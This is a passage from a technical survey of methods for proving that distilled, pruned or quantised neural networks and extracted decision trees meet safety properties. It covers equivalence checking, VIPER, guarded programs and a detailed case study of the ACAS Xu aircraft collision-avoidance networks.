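Engineers who have already proved a property of the source can reuse parts of that proof for the copy. An earlier system, FANC, does this with templates. A template is a set of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the network is known to give the right answer. The verifier adapts the templates to the copy and rechecks them. If the copy's values at that layer fall inside one of these templates, the verifier doesn't need to analyse the later layers again. The templates suit particular kinds of question,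 such as whether changing a patch of an image can change its classification.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses a different part of the proof. Its verifier tries combinations of neurons being on (positive) or off to find an input that breaks the safety rule. Once it has fixed enough neurons, the remaining constraints are simple inequalities, and a solver can often show that no input satisfies them all. The verifier then drops the neurons in that combination that are not needed for the contradiction. The rest form a minimal unsat core, and the verifier can skip any other combination that contains it.

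In the single-neuron example, the core is that the neuron can't be off for inputs between 0 and 1, because 0.83x + 0.10 is never negative in that range. To reuse this core for the copy, the verifier only has to check that 0.75x + 0.125 is never negative there either. If a core no longer holds, the verifier searches that part of the problem again. The result is a direct proof that the copy obeys the rule, so the source needs no margin.

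Li and Li tried this on quantised versions of the 45 collision-avoidance networks. In 94% of cases, at least 95% of the source's cores still held for the copy. Verification was on average 14.1 times as fast as starting from scratch, and the method settled 34% of the cases that had previously timed out.

Pruning damaged the proofs more. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small digit classifiers, none with more than 200 hidden neurons. At least 80% of the cores survived in only about half the cases, and at most 20% survived in a sixth of them. The search was still faster by an average factor of 9.2, but in three cases the old proof misdirected it and made it much slower.

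These figures compare MUC-G4 with Li and Li's own slow, basic solver. They chose it so that other tools' search methods would not affect the comparison, and they admit that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The speed-ups do not show that MUC-G4 would beat α,β-CROWN, although Li and Li suggest it could work with a faster verifier.

### Copies with a different architecture

VeryDiff's formula uses W₁ − W₂, which has no meaning for a distilled student with fewer layers than its source. The formula may also be unsuitable for a student with the same architecture if it was trained from scratch, because its neurons may compute the same features as the source's but in different positions. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, but it can make W₁ − W₂ large.

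*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does not need matching layers. Its tool, NNEquiv, sends the input region through the source and splits it wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. Within each piece, every ReLU has a fixed state, so the source's output is a linear function of the input. NNEquiv then sends each piece through the student and splits it further in the same way. Within each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same input, so a standard optimisation program can find the largest difference between them.

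The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. To limit this, NNEquiv first computes a rough zonotope bound and splits a piece only if that bound is too loose. This and other improvements cut the total time for nine test problems from about 15 hours to 26 minutes.

Two of the problems compared collision-avoidance networks with smaller students. NNEquiv took 85 and 109 seconds to prove that each student's outputs stayed within 0.05 of its source's. The proofs cover only selected parts of the input space, where the researchers had trained the students in a way that made a close match likely.

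Teuber and colleagues also tried ReluDiff, an older difference-tracking tool, on copies with the source's architecture. It was fast when the weights had only been rounded from 32 to 16 bits, which changed them by 0.00009 on average. When the copies had been retrained, the weights changed by 0.48 on average, and ReluDiff was slower than NNEquiv or ran out of time. ReluDiff therefore needs similar weights as well as matching layers to work well.

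NNEquiv was better at finding disagreements than at proving agreement. With two minutes for each region, it found a disagreement in 890 of 900 regions known to contain one. Engineers can add the inputs on which the networks disagree to the training data and distil again.

Chen and colleagues combine a bound on the difference with this kind of retraining. They call the bound an approximate bisimulation error, a term from control theory. For two networks with the same inputs, it is the largest distance between their outputs over the region. To compute it, they use a method from earlier research that merges the two networks into one and calculates every output the merged network can reach.

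They also argue that ordinary distillation tends to reduce this error. In distillation, engineers often divide all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If T is large and the scores are centred on zero, each training step changes the copy's score sᵢ for option i roughly in proportion to

(tᵢ − sᵢ) / (N T²)

where tᵢ is the source's score and N is the number of options. Training therefore pulls each score towards the source's, much as if it were minimising the squared difference. But it does this only at the sampled inputs, while the bisimulation error concerns the worst input in the whole region. A low training loss is thus no substitute for computing the bound.

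Their procedure computes the bound, finds the inputs where the networks differ most, corrects the training data there, distils again, and repeats. This reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.069 in the toy example mentioned earlier. The source network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the student had two hidden layers of five, and both took only two inputs. The experiment shows that the procedure can work across architectures, but not whether it would work for a network of practical size.

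### Training a copy that is easier to verify

Engineers can also use distillation to produce a network that is easier to verify. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues do this by lowering the network's Lipschitz constant L. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L × d.

This matters for a verifier such as ReachNN, which calculates where a controlled system could be at each moment. ReachNN replaces the network with a polynomial, measures the error at a grid of sample points and uses L to bound the error in between. A larger L requires a finer grid. For a controller with three inputs, reducing L from 244.3 to 13.1 would cut the number of points needed for the same accuracy between samples by a factor of about 6,500.

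Training the student has two objectives, matching the source's outputs and lowering L. If both require similar changes to the weights, the algorithm updates the weights in a direction midway between the two. If they conflict, it uses the change for one objective and removes the part that would work against the other. It normally gives priority to matching the source, and switches to lowering L once the match is good enough.

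Fan and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that has to drive around an obstacle and reach a target area at the 40th time step. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. It succeeded in every simulation they ran, but ReachNN could not prove that it always would:

| Lipschitz constant (upper estimate) | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (source) | No proof; bounds too loose by step 15 | 13 hours |
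| 100.0 (student) | No proof; bounds too loose by step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| 13.1 (student) | Proved safe and on target | 1.3 hours |

The last student turns more slowly than the source and passes nearer to the obstacle, so it is not a close copy. This is acceptable because the proof is about the student itself and covers the whole journey, including how each steering decision affects the next.

The benefit of a lower L depends on the verifier. The tool Verisig failed on a similar car controller even after distillation had lowered L to 17.1. In a simpler control problem, a third tool, Sherlock, verified each of three networks in six seconds, although L ranged from 8.3 to 93.6. Engineers therefore need to know which tool will check the student before they decide what to train it for.

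### Checking the bound in Lean

All these verifiers are large programs that may contain bugs. In the tests of VeryDiff, the well-known verifier Marabou returned 13 false counterexamples to properties that all the other tools had proved. Such errors waste time, but a bug that produced a false proof could lead someone to use an unsafe copy.

Proving the bound in Lean reduces this risk, and LeanCert is a library for proving such numerical bounds. For the single-neuron example, the theorem would state that for every x between 0 and 1,

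|ReLU(0.83x + 0.10) − ReLU(0.75x + 0.125)| ≤ 0.055

Both expressions inside the ReLUs are positive when x is at least 0, so we can drop the ReLUs. The difference is then 0.08x − 0.025. Since x is between 0 and 1, this lies between −0.025 and 0.055.

For a larger network, a fast unverified tool could do the search and give Lean a list of regions with a bound for each. Lean would only need to check that the regions cover all the inputs and that each bound is correct. In the example with x from −1 to 1, the list would be the three rows of the earlier table. The list for a real network could be very long, since every extra cut adds another region.

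The theorem also has to describe the numbers the chip uses. A chip with 32-bit arithmetic stores 0.75 and 0.125 exactly, but it stores 0.83 as roughly 0.82999998 and may round again when it multiplies and adds. Errors of that size are harmless in this example because 0.015 of the margin is unused, but the proof has to include them before it applies to the deployed copy.

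## Turning a policy into a decision tree or program that can be proved safe

Engineers can also distil a network into another kind of model, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a leaf that names an action. A tiny tree for the motor controller might command 6 volts if the shaft is more than 50 revolutions per minute too slow, and 2 volts otherwise. Anyone can check that this tree obeys the 10-volt rule by reading its two leaves.

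If engineers deploy the tree, a proof about it applies to the running system, however badly the tree imitates the network. If they deploy the network and keep the tree as evidence, they also have to show that the proved property holds for the network. For that they usually cite fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which the tree and the network choose the same action.

### Imitating a network with a tree

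Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, it scored only 104 points out of 200. They did much better by training a network and then fitting a tree to imitate it.

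The simplest way to imitate a network is to record what it does and fit a tree to the records. But the records contain only situations that the network gets into, so after one mistake the tree may face a situation it wasn't trained on. An earlier method, DAgger, solves this by letting the copy act and then looking up what the source would have done in each situation the copy reached.

Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger in a method they call VIPER:

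1. Let the source act, and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree act, and record the situations it meets with the action the source would have chosen in each.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The weight of a situation s is V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the source's expected total reward from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the source would lose by taking the worst action in s. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

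The weights matter because the reward lost to mistakes can grow quickly with the length of a run. Suppose the copy departs from the source on a share ε of its steps. Over T steps it makes about εT mistakes, and if each loses at most u points of reward, the total loss is at most uεT. In cart-pole, one mistake can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so u can be nearly as large as T, and the possible loss grows with T². With 200 steps and ε = 1%, the copy makes only two mistakes on average, but the bound on the loss is about 400 points, twice the maximum score.

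Bastani and colleagues instead weight each mistake by how much it hurts performance. They prove that the loss then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the copy is accurate where mistakes are serious. The theorem does not strictly cover trees, because no known way of training them gives the guarantees the proof requires.

They also show how misleading fidelity can be, with an example similar to walking along a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to the highest reward, and the far right end offers almost as much. The source walks left and goes through the door. Suppose reaching either end takes 100 decisions. A copy that always walks left agrees with the source on 99 of them but misses the door and earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right agrees only once and earns nearly the maximum.

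On Atari's version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves) that scored perfectly, whereas DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Both trees took a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the screen image. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that on the original Atari Pong, VIPER's weighting gave no better trees on average than plain DAgger for a given size. Trees that test one number at a time also scored well below the network there. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

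### What the proofs found

A proof about how a controller behaves over time also needs a model of the world it acts on. Nobody had the equations for Atari's Pong, so Bastani and colleagues wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this version perfectly in tests.

Five numbers describe the state of this game: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position. The tree's tests divide the possible states into regions. Within each region the tree always moves the paddle the same way, so linear formulas give the next state. The researchers used the automatic solver Z3 to search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, every ball returns and the same argument applies again, so the player never loses.

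Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, although nobody could rule out others. Distillation had therefore introduced an error that the tests had not revealed. Bastani and colleagues corrected the tree by adding one condition at the top, and Z3 then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

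A decision tree with a single test got a perfect score on cart-pole. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that this tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

Trees were also much faster to check for robustness to small changes in the input. Checking the 769-node Pong tree took just under 3 seconds per situation. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller now.

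### A program that guards the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a program and its safety proof together. The proof takes the form of an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. They describe the set with a formula E that has three properties:

- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
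- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E never increases when the program acts

E is then never positive in any state the system can reach, so the system never reaches an unsafe one.

For example, suppose a trolley on a rail starts within 1 metre of the centre and must never be more than 3 metres away. At each step, a program moves it halfway back to the centre. If x is the trolley's distance from the centre, the formula E(x) = x² − 4 works. E is at most −3 at the start and at least 5 in the unsafe region. Each step changes x to x/2, which lowers E by 0.75x². The invariant is therefore the stretch of rail within 2 metres of the centre.

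To find such a program for a real controller, a user first supplies the program's general form, which for a pendulum that has to stay upright could be θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × angular velocity. The search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ until the program's actions resemble the network's in simulation, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It then looks for a suitable E. If it finds none, it tries again with a smaller set of starting states. Once it finds one, it picks a starting state that the proof does not cover and looks for another program for that state. The result is a set of simple formulas with conditions for switching between them, and one pendulum with a tight safety limit needed three formulas.

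Because the proof covers only the program, Zhu and colleagues run the program and the network together. At each step, a guard predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard uses the program's action. Suppose the trolley is 1.5 metres from the centre. If the network's action would move it to 1.9 metres, the guard allows it. If the network's action would move it to 2.3 metres, the guard uses the program's action instead, which moves the trolley to 0.75 metres.

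The safety of this arrangement doesn't depend on how closely the program imitates the network. If the imitation is poor, the guard may interrupt more often than necessary, which lowers performance. The same idea can work with other trusted fallbacks, such as the original lookup table in aircraft collision avoidance.

The search succeeded on all 15 systems in the main experiment. In seven of them, the network never failed in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps and the guard never intervened. The table shows five of the others. "Steps to settle" is the average time the system took to reach a steady state.

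| System | Failures without guard | Interventions by guard | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard prevented all the failures and kept most of the network's speed, whereas the program alone sometimes took about three times as long to settle. The guard usually added 2% to 10% to the computing time, but it added 21% for the oscillator, where the network kept moving back towards the limit.

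Even when such a simple program is safe, a network can help find it. Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a linear program directly for a pendulum whose controller may use only small forces, but failed. They quickly found a suitable program by imitating a network.

The guarantee depends on the equations that describe the system, because both the proof and the guard's predictions use them. When the system changes, engineers can replace the guard without retraining the network. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, finding a new guard took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500.

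### Learning a model of the world

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, address the case where the environment's equations are unknown. They watch the source policy act and train three things at once: a map from real states to between 512 and 65,536 abstract states, a table of probabilities for moving between the abstract states, and a distilled policy that chooses its actions from the abstract state. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of events in such a table, can then calculate how likely the distilled policy is to fail.

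The answer is right for the table, but the table only approximates the world. Let L be the average error in its predictions of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a finite total over an endless run, the method discounts the future, so an event t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1. An error of L at every step can then add up to

γL + γ²L + γ³L + … = γL / (1 − γ)

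This bounds the average gap between the computed probability of failure and the true one. Engineers can estimate L to within 0.01, with 99.5% confidence, by running the distilled policy for about 33,000 steps.

In most of the experiments, on five standard control problems, the estimate of L was between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues describe these values as upper bounds on the gap, but their formula also multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a common choice, that factor is 99 and the bound is at least 19.8, which is useless because a probability can't be off by more than 1. For L = 0.2, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.83, and then an event six steps ahead gets only a third of its full weight. The real gap may be much smaller, since the estimate of L partly counts ordinary randomness as error, but nobody has proved that it is.

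The bound also covers only the distilled policy, so engineers have to deploy that policy rather than the source. This need not reduce performance, because the distilled policy eventually scored about as well as the source. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) presents a follow-up method that distils up to ten times faster and generally produces a better abstract model.

### Rewriting the network exactly

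If the tree always chooses the same action as the network, engineers don't need to measure its fidelity. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) achieve this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* by calculating the tree from the network's weights instead of fitting it to samples. Each test in their trees uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it can divide the input space along a slanted line.

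For example, suppose a network receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The decision tree first tests whether x₁ is positive, because the ReLU bends at zero. If x₁ isn't positive, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network picks action 1. If it is, the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁, so the tree then tests whether x₁ is greater than 0.001. The network picks action 3 if it is and action 1 if it isn't. The finished tree has two tests and three leaves.

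For larger networks, the algorithm adds a test for each ReLU that can still be either on or off, then compares the final scores. It leaves out branches that no input can reach. Chang and colleagues prove that the resulting tree agrees with the network on every input. A safety proof for the tree therefore also covers the network, so engineers can keep running the network, which may be faster. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on the chip could still change the action very close to a boundary such as x₁ = 0.001.

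The main obstacle is the size of the tree. The bound on its number of nodes is the width of the network's widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. That is manageable for a controller with two or four inputs but far too large for one that reads a camera image.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their small networks, which had hidden layers of up to 32 neurons, in less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for a car that has to climb a hill, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. But when they analysed a whole run of the car at once, verification exceeded the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps with the network and beyond 64 with the tree. For cart-pole, neither version could get past 10 steps this way, so they used a rougher method that works through a run in short stages.

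### Reading a program from a network's internals

Some networks have learned a procedure that a person could write down. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that looks for that procedure in the network's internal values and writes it as a Python program. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next.

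One of their networks had learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states, recorded at 10,000 points, formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the sum and the carry. MIPS replaced each hidden state with its cluster, which turned the network into a lookup table, and then searched for short formulas that reproduce the table. For input digits c and d and a carry b, it found:

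- new digit = b XOR c XOR d (1 if an odd number of them are 1)
- new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the usual method of column addition. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those in the tests. They had to do part of this work by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, though the networks performed all 62 without error in tests. It often failed because the hidden states were too noisy to sort into clean clusters. In other cases the network had stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most common number in a list. The Dafny proof covers the extracted program and does not show that the network adds long numbers correctly, so it is useful mainly to someone who deploys the program.

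Tracr works in the opposite direction, compiling programs in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, into the weights of a transformer (*Tracr*, 2023). It first translates them into an intermediate language called Craft, which serves as assembly code. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that Tracr stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables and approximates continuous functions to a required accuracy. The weights come from rules rather than training, so in principle someone could prove Tracr correct much as Leroy proved CompCert correct.

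Researchers mainly use Tracr to test interpretability tools, because they know in advance how a compiled network works. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) also uses it to generate pairs of programs and weights, and trains a model on them to recover the program from the weights. But success on compiled networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Tracr's networks often have more layers than they need, and researchers have had to process them further to make their weights resemble those of trained networks. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) mentions that Friedman and colleagues took another approach, restricting a transformer during training so that it always corresponds to a readable program.

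### Proving the trees and flying the network

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) proves results about decision trees and then applies them to the networks that the trees imitate. In the main test, five simulated drones send each other short coded messages as they try to reach three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps.

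The researchers fitted a decision tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. With only the drone's raw observations as input, the trees matched the networks' choices 78.2% of the time. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised agreement to 97.9%. The researchers then translated the trees into a model for the model checker PRISM, which calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision during a run, below their limit of 1%. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety.

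To connect this result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal state a bound. If the tree and the network disagree on a share ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, then

risk of the network ≤ risk of the tree + H × ε

The proof compares a run of the network with a run of the tree that starts in the same state and has the same random events. The runs are identical as long as the network and the tree choose the same actions. So if the network's run includes a collision, either the tree's run includes it too or the two disagreed at some earlier step. The network's risk is therefore at most the tree's risk plus the probability of at least one disagreement. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of disagreement at each step, which is H × ε if ε is the average disagreement rate over the run.

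With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The bound is even weaker for the whole team, because fidelity was measured for each drone separately and the runs can diverge as soon as any one of the five disagrees with its tree. The term could then be as large as 5 × 4.2 = 21.

Even if a tree is proved safe, its high fidelity to the network is not enough to prove that the network is safe. For example, the tree might never crash, while the network chooses a different action at a random 2.1% of steps and crashes every time it does. Fidelity would be 97.9%, but the network's chance of surviving 200 steps would be only 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%.

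To keep the total below 1%, the added term must stay below 0.7%, so ε could be at most 0.007/200 = 0.0035%. That is one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions, a rate 600 times lower than Farooq and Iqbal measured. This calculation still treats the five drones as one. Their sample of 20,000 test decisions was too small to confirm such a low rate, because even finding no disagreements would show only that the rate is probably below 0.015%.

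Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares, which is somewhat reassuring. But at 4.2 disagreements per drone in a full run, that is still about 0.29 per drone with another drone nearby, and an earlier disagreement can also lead a drone into danger.

The claim that safety carries over to the networks therefore rests on simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% computed for the trees. This is good evidence that the networks seldom collide in this simulator when they start from random positions. But the simulation tested the networks directly, so the researchers could have obtained this evidence without the trees. The results for the trees and networks also matched less closely on other requirements. For example, PRISM predicted that the drones would reach all three targets in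 43.8% of runs, and the networks did so in 48.2%.

Even the result for the trees is an estimate. PRISM could not handle all the drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked each pair separately and added up the collision probabilities. If the probability for each pair is right, the sum is an upper bound on the chance that any pair collides. But each drone also reacts to drones outside the pair, and the researchers modelled those with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs.

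Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. Added to their estimate of 0.41% for seven drones, this gives a worst case of 2.09%, although they write that the result remains "well below the 1% safety threshold". Five drones form ten pairs, so their worst case is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1%, which is also over the threshold.

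The figure of 0.08 may be too pessimistic. It is the amount by which the overall collision estimate shifted when the data was halved, and the estimates for single pairs were only 0.008% to 0.042%. However, this test measures how sensitive the result is to the amount of data and does not set an upper limit on the error. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect would raise the figure for five drones to about 0.8%, but they have not yet done this.

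Flying the drones with the trees instead of the networks would make the disagreement term unnecessary. It would still require the ranges, or some other way to bound the error in modeling the remaining drones.

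## A full case: replacing an aircraft collision-avoidance table with networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, ACAS Xu calculates where another aircraft is and, if necessary, commands the drone to turn. Its decisions come from a table of several gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers have trained small neural networks to imitate the table.

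The source here is a table that anyone with the file can read entry by entry. Researchers have checked the networks' individual decisions, the encounters that result from those decisions, and the networks' agreement with the table.

### The table and the networks

Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the system's previous order. For each situation, the table scores five possible orders, called advisories. Four are turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The fifth, "clear of conflict", does not restrict how the drone flies.

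Engineers computed the scores by optimisation. They modelled an encounter as a series of partly random movements, assigned penalties to collisions and disruptive alerts, and calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system can look up the nearest situation in the table and choose the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) starts from a table of scores that fills hundreds of gigabytes. The researchers thinned it by a factor of 180, to a little over 2 gigabytes, which left five scores for each of 120 million situations. They then trained one network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce these scores. With ordinary training, which minimises the squared error, the network chose the same advisory as the table in only 72% to 74% of the situations that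 called for a turn, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. They then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised the share to between 90% and 94%.

Later researchers used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. VeryDiff analysed pruned copies of these networks.

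Published sizes for the table and the networks differ. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) gives 2 gigabytes for the table and 2.4 megabytes for the 45 networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, give 2 gigabytes and 5 megabytes. Pagetti (2023) gives 4 gigabytes and 3 megabytes. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, also give 4 gigabytes for the table, but 150 megabytes for the networks.

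Some of these differences are easy to explain. The table exists in several versions, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one with five parts of 944 megabytes each. The 5-megabyte figure matches the size of the text file in which Julian and colleagues saved their single network. Each network of the later design has 13,305 weights and constants. At four bytes per value, all 45 networks take 2.4 megabytes in total, so the 150-megabyte figure does not fit this design.

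### Proofs about single decisions

The best-known checks on the 45 networks are ten properties that researchers published with the verifier Reluplex in 2017. One of them requires the network to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Verifying the properties originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. They are now a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. That makes 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

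These are open-loop properties, meaning each concerns a single decision, so they do not imply that the aircraft stay apart. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the network outputs a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, then left again. Every output is a turn, so the network satisfies the property, but the drone keeps flying almost straight at the intruder. A proof that rules this out needs a model of how the aircraft move.

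A network can also fail an open-loop check and still keep the aircraft apart. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) studied networks for ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and checked whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in each box. All 45 networks they tested failed this check somewhere, and one matched the table throughout only 67% of the volume sampled. They still proved that these networks avoid collisions when both aircraft fly at certain fixed speeds, the intruder flies straight and the drone turns exactly as advised.

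### Following whole encounters

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions at all the speeds the networks are designed for. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors make no errors, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A collision occurs when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range.

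Following every possible encounter forwards would mean examining a huge number of harmless ones, so Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards. They also round each situation before giving it to the networks, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The networks then receive a limited number of different inputs, so the researchers can run them on each relevant input instead of analysing their layers. The method has five steps:

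1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude. This gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on each rounded situation in that earlier set, and keep only the situations in which they would issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
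4. Repeat from the remaining situations. If none remain, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.
5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the rounding finer and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened without rounding. In one case, the networks turned the drone as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into that path.

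Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran considered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises. With finer rounding, they proved that no collision is possible in this range. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision at 964.1.

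The proof applies only to the networks with rounded inputs. Engineers could make it apply to a real drone by building the same rounding into its software. The networks would then behave like a large table again, but need little memory. Because Bak and Tran run the networks, their results also account for rounding errors inside the networks, as long as the drone's chip computes the same numbers.

They also tested how well random simulation finds collisions. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, an average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a collision. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the more surprising cases. At the same altitude, every simulated collision involved an intruder flying at more than 927 feet per second, but the backward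 search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390. In that case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

In random simulations by Sheikhi and Bak that varied all the starting conditions, collisions were 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder turned at a constant rate as when it flew straight. No system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that deliberately steers towards the drone.

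### Safety without a time limit

Many closed-loop verifiers follow a system for only a fixed period, often seconds, because their approximation errors grow with time. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid this limit by using an existing proof about the aircraft. They apply their method to the vertical version of the collision-avoidance system, which issues commands to climb or descend.

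The existing proof, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), concerns a rule that states which advisories are acceptable in each situation. Roughly, an advisory is acceptable if the aircraft could follow it from then on without a collision. For example, suppose an aircraft and an intruder 250 feet above it are both flying level and will pass in 10 seconds. "Do not climb" is acceptable, because the aircraft stays at least 250 feet below the intruder. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute" is unacceptable, because (ignoring the time needed to speed up) the aircraft would climb 250 feet in those 10 seconds and hit the intruder.

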